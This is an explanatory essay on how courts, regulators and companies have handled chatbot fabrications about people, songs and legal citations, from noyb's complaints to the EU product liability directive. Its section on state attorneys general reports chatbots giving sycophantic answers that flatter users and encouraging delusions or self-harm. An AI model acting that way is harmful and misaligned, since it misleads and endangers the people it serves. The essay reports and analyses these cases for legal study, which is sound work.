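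Fine-tuning could probably correct a model's answers about one man, though developers would have to check that the correction worked when questions were worded differently. Doing this for everyone who complains would be riskier, since Gekhman and colleagues found that training a model on unfamiliar facts can increase its errors on other subjects. For a private person, it is simpler to have the model decline to answer. noyb came close to asking for this in 2024, when it objected that ChatGPT gave wrong birthdays instead of telling users that it lacked the data, but it did not include abstention in its requests.

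OpenAI told the BBC that Holmen's case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). The group accepted that web search had since made the answer less likely to recur. Retrieval may therefore have dealt with much of the problem before any regulator ruled on it.

Both complaints ended up with the Irish regulator because OpenAI has its main European establishment in Ireland. The first was still pending 19 months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Jansen reported in October 2026, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, that the Irish regulator was handling Holmen's complaint.

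Italy's regulator acted faster, temporarily restricting ChatGPT in March 2023, partly over inaccurate answers. It lifted the restriction after OpenAI agreed to changes that included a way to request correction or erasure. The regulator later fined OpenAI €15 million. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes this as the only final European enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period, and lists violations over the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. According to ADVANT Nctm's *WHY DID THE COURT OF ROME ANNUL THE DATA PROTECTION AUTHORITY’S ORDER* (2026), the court decided only that the regulator lacked jurisdiction, and it did not examine the alleged violations.

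### Does a model store facts about people?

The right to demand changes to a model itself, and not just to its answers, depends on whether the model contains personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that it does not. A model splits the invented name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters record how fragments tend to follow one another. No fragment identifies anyone, unlike a vehicle identification number, which points to one car and so to its owner. On this view, the GDPR's accuracy principle does not apply to the model, but people can still ask the organisation running a chatbot to correct false answers about them.

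The argument about fragments proves little, because a printed page can identify someone even though no single letter on it does. Hamburg's better argument is that recovering training data usually takes a skilled attack, and that a correct answer might be a coincidence. That is plausible for one obscure detail, but it doesn't explain how assistants correctly give the birthdays of thousands of well-known people when asked, or how Allen-Zhu and Li's models reproduced the birth dates of invented people who appeared only in their training data.

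The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, took a different position from Hamburg in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). It concluded that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting such data out, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant, and regulators must judge this case by case. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), likewise stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

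The Board also recognised that a model can produce personal data that are inaccurate because it inferred them statistically. This explanation fits Holmen's case better than a stored error. But the Irish regulator had asked about anonymity and the lawfulness of training, so the opinion doesn't settle how a company should correct a fabrication.

Jansen, a privacy specialist at Volkswagen, and a co-author reject the stored-error explanation. They argue that a hallucination is new content and "an inherent feature of probabilistic models". In their view, it counts as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. They link to OpenAI's 2025 preprint on why models hallucinate, even though Kalai and colleagues deny there that a finished assistant must fabricate.

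OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it can't feasibly "untrain" a model, because training adjusts billions of parameters and leaves no stored copies to remove. Instead, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the company uses a blocklist to filter a person's details out of the model's output and excludes them from future training runs.

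A blocklist can stop a particular false statement, but it may hide true ones too. OpenAI also has to verify that the details belong to the person asking, which is hard for someone with a common name. For public figures, the company has since developed a way to block individual details.

Filtering the training text makes sense when a model repeats a damaging claim from that text, but it could make fabrication worse. Removing text about a person leaves the model with less information about them, and it may guess at what is missing unless post-training has taught it to decline.

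### Memorised lyrics and pictures

Copyright owners have asked courts a similar question, and two answers arrived within a week of each other in November 2025.

In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts, and that users are responsible for the output because they write the prompts. The regional court rejected both arguments. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be chance, so the models must have memorised them, and it treated memorisation in the parameters as copying. It held OpenAI responsible for the output because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models.

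In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training, which took place outside the United Kingdom, and argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy". The High Court disagreed because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. This decision conflicts with the Munich one less than it seems to, because the Munich court had seen whole lyrics that the model produced, while Getty did not argue that its pictures were stored inside Stable Diffusion.

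A memorised lyric is almost the opposite of a fabrication, since the complaint is that the model reproduced the words accurately. Comparing the model to a lossy compressed file accounts for both, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Developers can remove a song from the training text or block outputs that match it, but neither works for a false statement that nobody has written before. GEMA also complained that ChatGPT attributed altered lyrics to real songwriters, which is much closer to fabrication, and the Munich court dismissed that part of the claim.

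### Leaving users to check

If errors can't be prevented, the remaining option is to tell people about them. Judges have often taken this approach, and some have explained why the errors occur. Guidance issued to judges in England and Wales in December 2023 said that public chatbots do not draw on authoritative databases and that they predict the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee wrote that AI tools are only as good as their data, do not understand the text they generate, and may combine accurate information into something false.

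The bad-data, missing-knowledge and architectural explanations would each suggest a different technical fix, but in both documents they lead to the same advice to check the output. This is reasonable for a professional body, which can discipline lawyers but has no power over training data.

The duty also predates chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, Judge Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers under existing rules for filing a brief with cases ChatGPT had fabricated. Some judges added their own rules. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the output against a legal database or printed reports. A federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar requirement in late 2023 and dropped it the following year.

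In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings. It also found that guidance alone was not enough, and called on the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical measures.

The errors have continued. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material, citing a database kept by Damien Charlotin of HEC Paris. Most involve people representing themselves. The database covers invented citations and "other hallucinated content", according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), so the number with invented citations is somewhat smaller.

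British counts vary with the definition. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In one of those 25, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep, which is a misuse of AI but not invented law.

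These figures rise when more people use chatbots and when opponents and judges check citations more carefully. They also leave out false citations that nobody noticed, so none of them measures how often chatbots fabricate.

The cause of a false citation can be uncertain. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, in which the brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly but denied using generative AI to write that section, and the court did not establish where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that an incident tracker still listed the case as an AI failure. The ruling did not depend on the cause. The court struck out the citations, referred the lawyer for possible discipline and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether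 or not they use AI.

The verification rule doesn't depend on any explanation of fabrication, so its spread is poor evidence that an explanation shaped the law. The rule can work well for invented cases, because someone who searches for the citation will find nothing. It works less well when the case exists but the tool misstates it, as some of the legal research tools did, because the lawyer then has to read the judgment. People without a lawyer have the most difficulty, since they often turn to a chatbot because they can't afford professional help and may not have the training to spot such an error. They may also have no professional licence at risk if they fail to check.

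### When is a warning enough?

In May 2025 a judge in Georgia decided the first major American defamation case over a chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was false and published nothing. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because no reasonable reader who had seen its warnings and knew what the journalist knew would have taken the answer as fact. The judge also found that OpenAI had not been negligent, because it had tried to reduce errors and had warned users about them.

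European regulators had taken nearly the opposite view a year earlier. ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes the EDPB's task force on ChatGPT, which expected users to take the answers as accurate. The task force considered warnings useful for transparency but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The two bodies were applying different laws. Defamation depends on what a reader would believe, but the GDPR requires a company to keep data accurate regardless.

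In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published the most detailed official inquiry, which covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attributed fabrication to the way the models predict the most likely next word, which may not be the most accurate one. OpenAI had given them the same explanation. English judges conclude from it that users should be careful, but the federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had broken its duty of accuracy. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy because Quebec's law is narrower.

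The regulators objected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without measuring how accurate it was about people, though they did not require every answer to be true. When they asked for figures, the company referred them to a third-party study that gave ChatGPT a hallucination rate of 3 per cent. In its full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered the study of limited relevance because it tested summaries of supplied documents. Two years earlier, noyb had cited a range of 3 to 27 per cent to show how inaccurate chatbots were. OpenAI and noyb were apparently relying on the same kind of summarisation test, which does not measure how often a chatbot gets a birthday wrong.

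The three regulators also found that the warnings were too easy to miss and that users had no adequate way to check answers, since GPT-3.5 gave no sources and GPT-4 gave them inconsistently. They left some of the checking to users but made the company responsible for enabling it. This seems better than a bare warning, because users can do little to verify an answer if they can't see where it came from.

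OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, but told the regulators that it had retired both models and made other changes during the inquiry. These included web search with links to sources, published assessments of accuracy, and new tests for GPT-5 using questions about people and places or requests for short biographies. The federal commissioner accepted the changes and later commitments as a conditional resolution. These measures could plausibly reduce fabrication or make it easier to detect. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to add web search anyway, so the assessments and tests are better evidence that the inquiry had an effect.

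### Holding companies responsible

Other decisions and demands concern what a company promised or how it designed its product. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It did not examine how the chatbot had produced the error, or even whether it used a language model. The compensation order gave the airline a reason to fix its chatbot but did not specify how to do so.

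The clearest American case about a claimed error rate involved Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Under a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces must explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them, or hire an independent auditor to support them. It must also tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

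Paxton's case depended on what the software's makers had said, not on why the software made things up. The remedy is workable but demanding. If a test of n summaries finds no severe errors, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, a company would therefore need people able to recognise severe errors to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. Few hospitals could run such a test themselves, which is a good argument for making the seller show its method.

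In December 2025 about 40 state attorneys general went further in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They demanded action on "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or are false or misleading. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits, public reporting of incidents, and the separation of safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue, among other measures. The last demand implies that commercial choices are part of the cause. This explanation is close to Schulman's point that human raters reward what sounds right, and to what Stone would call an inadvertent cause, or in some cases an intentional one.

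The attorneys general were writing mainly about chatbots that had encouraged delusions or self-harm. An audit for flattery would not necessarily detect a fabricated fact, such as an invented birthday. Their letter is also not legally binding, though they can sue.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta after its assistant falsely claimed that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. When they settled in August 2025, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. That remedy implies a different explanation for the fabrication, that it came from slanted training. This is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it in public. Reducing political bias would not have prevented the false story about Holmen, which had no political content.

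### Is a false answer a defective product?

Under product liability law, an injured person usually has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the maker was careless. The EU's new directive extends these rules to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove that the product was defective or caused the harm, a court may presume so once they have shown that it is likely.

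The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not damage to reputation. If an assistant gave a wrong figure for how much a lift can carry, a person hurt in the resulting accident might have a claim, but Holmen would not have one merely because ChatGPT had called him a murderer.

Even the injured person would have difficulty, because according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. The EU's highest court drew a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company could argue that a fabricated answer is like the newspaper's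 advice. The injured person could reply that the fault is in the software, which produces confident answers without grounds. No court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new directive.

An American judge made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide. She let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead if they concerned the design of its app, but not the ideas expressed in it. The companies later agreed to settle.

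Explanations of fabrication could matter more in product liability than in the other areas. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If fabrication is built into every language model, a company can argue that nobody is entitled to expect an assistant without it. But if fabrication depends on training choices, as the wide differences between models with equal knowledge suggest, the injured person can argue that a safer design was available. The directive limits this argument, since a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. Makers may avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that defence would be weak for companies that publish their own hallucination rates.

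### Official advice on measurement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile of generative AI risks in July 2024. NIST calls fabrication "confabulation", partly to avoid treating software as human, and describes it as a natural result of the design of generative models, which approximate the statistical distribution of their training data. The table lists actions from the profile that are relevant to false statements, with the errors each could catch.

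| Suggested action | What it could catch |
|---|---|
| Compare outputs with known correct answers | Fabrications on the subjects tested |
| Check sources and citations, before release and afterwards | Invented references, and misread ones if the checker opens the source |
| Use fact-checking techniques on generated information | False claims that a reliable reference covers |
| Verify the data used for fine-tuning and retrieval | Errors copied from bad documents |
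| Avoid judging performance from anecdotes or narrow tests | Exaggerated claims of reliability |

These measures are sensible, but they don't depend on NIST's explanation, since someone who blamed bad data or missing knowledge would recommend much the same list. A developer could also follow them, test a model thoroughly, and still release it even if it guesses whenever it lacks an answer.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves a similar gap. It requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or education, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions to state that level. The Act permits better measures than plain accuracy but does not require them, so a developer could still report plain accuracy, which rewards guessing.

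No law, ruling or official standard described here, including those of 2026, requires models to abstain when they don't know the answer or requires tests to deduct points for errors. The closest thing to a required refusal is OpenAI's commitment to Canada to test a measure that makes its models refuse to give the name or birth date of a public figure's child, even when the information is already public. The measure is meant to protect privacy, so the model would have to recognise whom a question is about, which is easier than recognising whether it knows the answer.
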